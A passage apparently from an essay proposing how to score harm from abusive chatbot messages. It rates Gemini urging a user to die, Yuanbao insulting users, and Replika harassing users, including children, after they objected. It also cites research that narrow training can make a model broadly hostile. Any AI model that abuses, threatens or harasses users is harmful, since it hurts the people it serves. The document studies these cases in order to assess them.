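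Known cases may also be a small fraction of the total. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the US reach the aviation regulator, which collects reports through more than ten systems. Nobody has a comparable figure for abusive chatbot replies. If one recipient in 100 complains publicly, each complaint represents 100 recipients, but if half complain, each represents two. Raters shouldn't guess the reporting rate and use it to calculate a total. They could give a range, which the developer could narrow by searching its logs.

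An abusive message might also be a sign of a deeper fault. Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can make a model broadly hostile, so a death wish in a homework chat could be part of a wider problem. That is a good reason to investigate quickly, but not to rate Reddy's suffering as worse than it was. Aviation regulators investigate near misses even though nobody was hurt. A database could similarly mark such cases as urgent without changing the harm score.

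On balance, a single unprompted message should usually get a low rating for realised harm, even when its wording is shocking. If it urges the user to die or self-harm, it should get a high rating for potential harm.

### Three cases rated

The following scores illustrate how much the method matters. They aren't an established scale, and another rater could reasonably change several of them by a point. The Yuanbao column covers the January 2026 insults, including those other users shared. The Replika column covers the harassment described in the 800 app store complaints.

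| Factor | What 1, 2 and 3 mean | Gemini | Yuanbao | Replika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Insulting; sexual or threatening; urges death or self-harm | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Directedness | About others; addressed to the user; also draws on a relationship or personal details | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Repetition | Once; several times in a day; over days or after an objection | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Duration of effect | Hours; days; weeks or longer | 2 | Unknown | 2 |
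| Vulnerability | No sign; some signs; children or people in crisis | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Number exposed | One known person; several; hundreds or more | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 10 | 9 to 11 | 16 |

The total is a bad measure because it rates "Please die" about the same as "Get lost", since Yuanbao gains points for repetition and for the number of users. How long Jianghan stayed upset determines which of the two scores higher, and no news report covered that. A rater who entered zero for the unknown duration would be recording no lasting harm only because nobody had interviewed Jianghan.

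Replika's score of 16 has a different problem because it combines details from a large set of reviews. The children, the sleepless nights and the advances that continued after an objection may not have coincided for any one user. If the chatbot pestered an adult for days, and the adult felt disgusted for an hour and then deleted the app, the case would score 11.

Separate scores avoid most of this. In the next table, realised harm is the most severe outcome that a user credibly reported, scored on the ladder of outcomes from momentary upset (1) through impaired daily functioning (3) to self-harm (5). Potential harm, scored on the same ladder, is the most severe outcome that the same output could be expected to cause among 1,000 users. Confidence, also from 1 to 5, is how well the evidence supports the realised harm score.

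| Score | Gemini | Yuanbao | Replika | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | 2 | 1 | 3 | Replika |
| Potential harm | 5 | 2 | 4 | Gemini |
| Confidence | 3 | 1 | 2 | Gemini |
| Realised and potential harm added | 7 | 3 | 7 | Tie |
| All three added | 10 | 4 | 9 | Gemini |

Confidence is moderate for Gemini because Reddy described his fear to reporters but nobody measured it. It is lower for Replika because the worst effects were reported in a few anonymous reviews. Yuanbao gets a 1 even though Tencent confirmed the insults from its logs, because the logs don't show how Jianghan felt.

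A regulator might attend to Replika's users first because Replika did the most known harm. It might also ask Google to explain the fault before it questions other companies, because Gemini's message was the most dangerous. Adding the scores for known harm and danger gives Replika and Gemini the same total, which hides these reasons for acting.

Adding confidence to the score is worse, because it rewards secrecy. Suppose Luka, the company behind Replika, released chat logs and follow-up interviews that fully confirmed the reviews. Confidence would rise from 2 to 5 and the combined score from 9 to 12, putting Replika above Gemini even though its users had suffered no more than before. Luka would have kept its lower score by publishing nothing.
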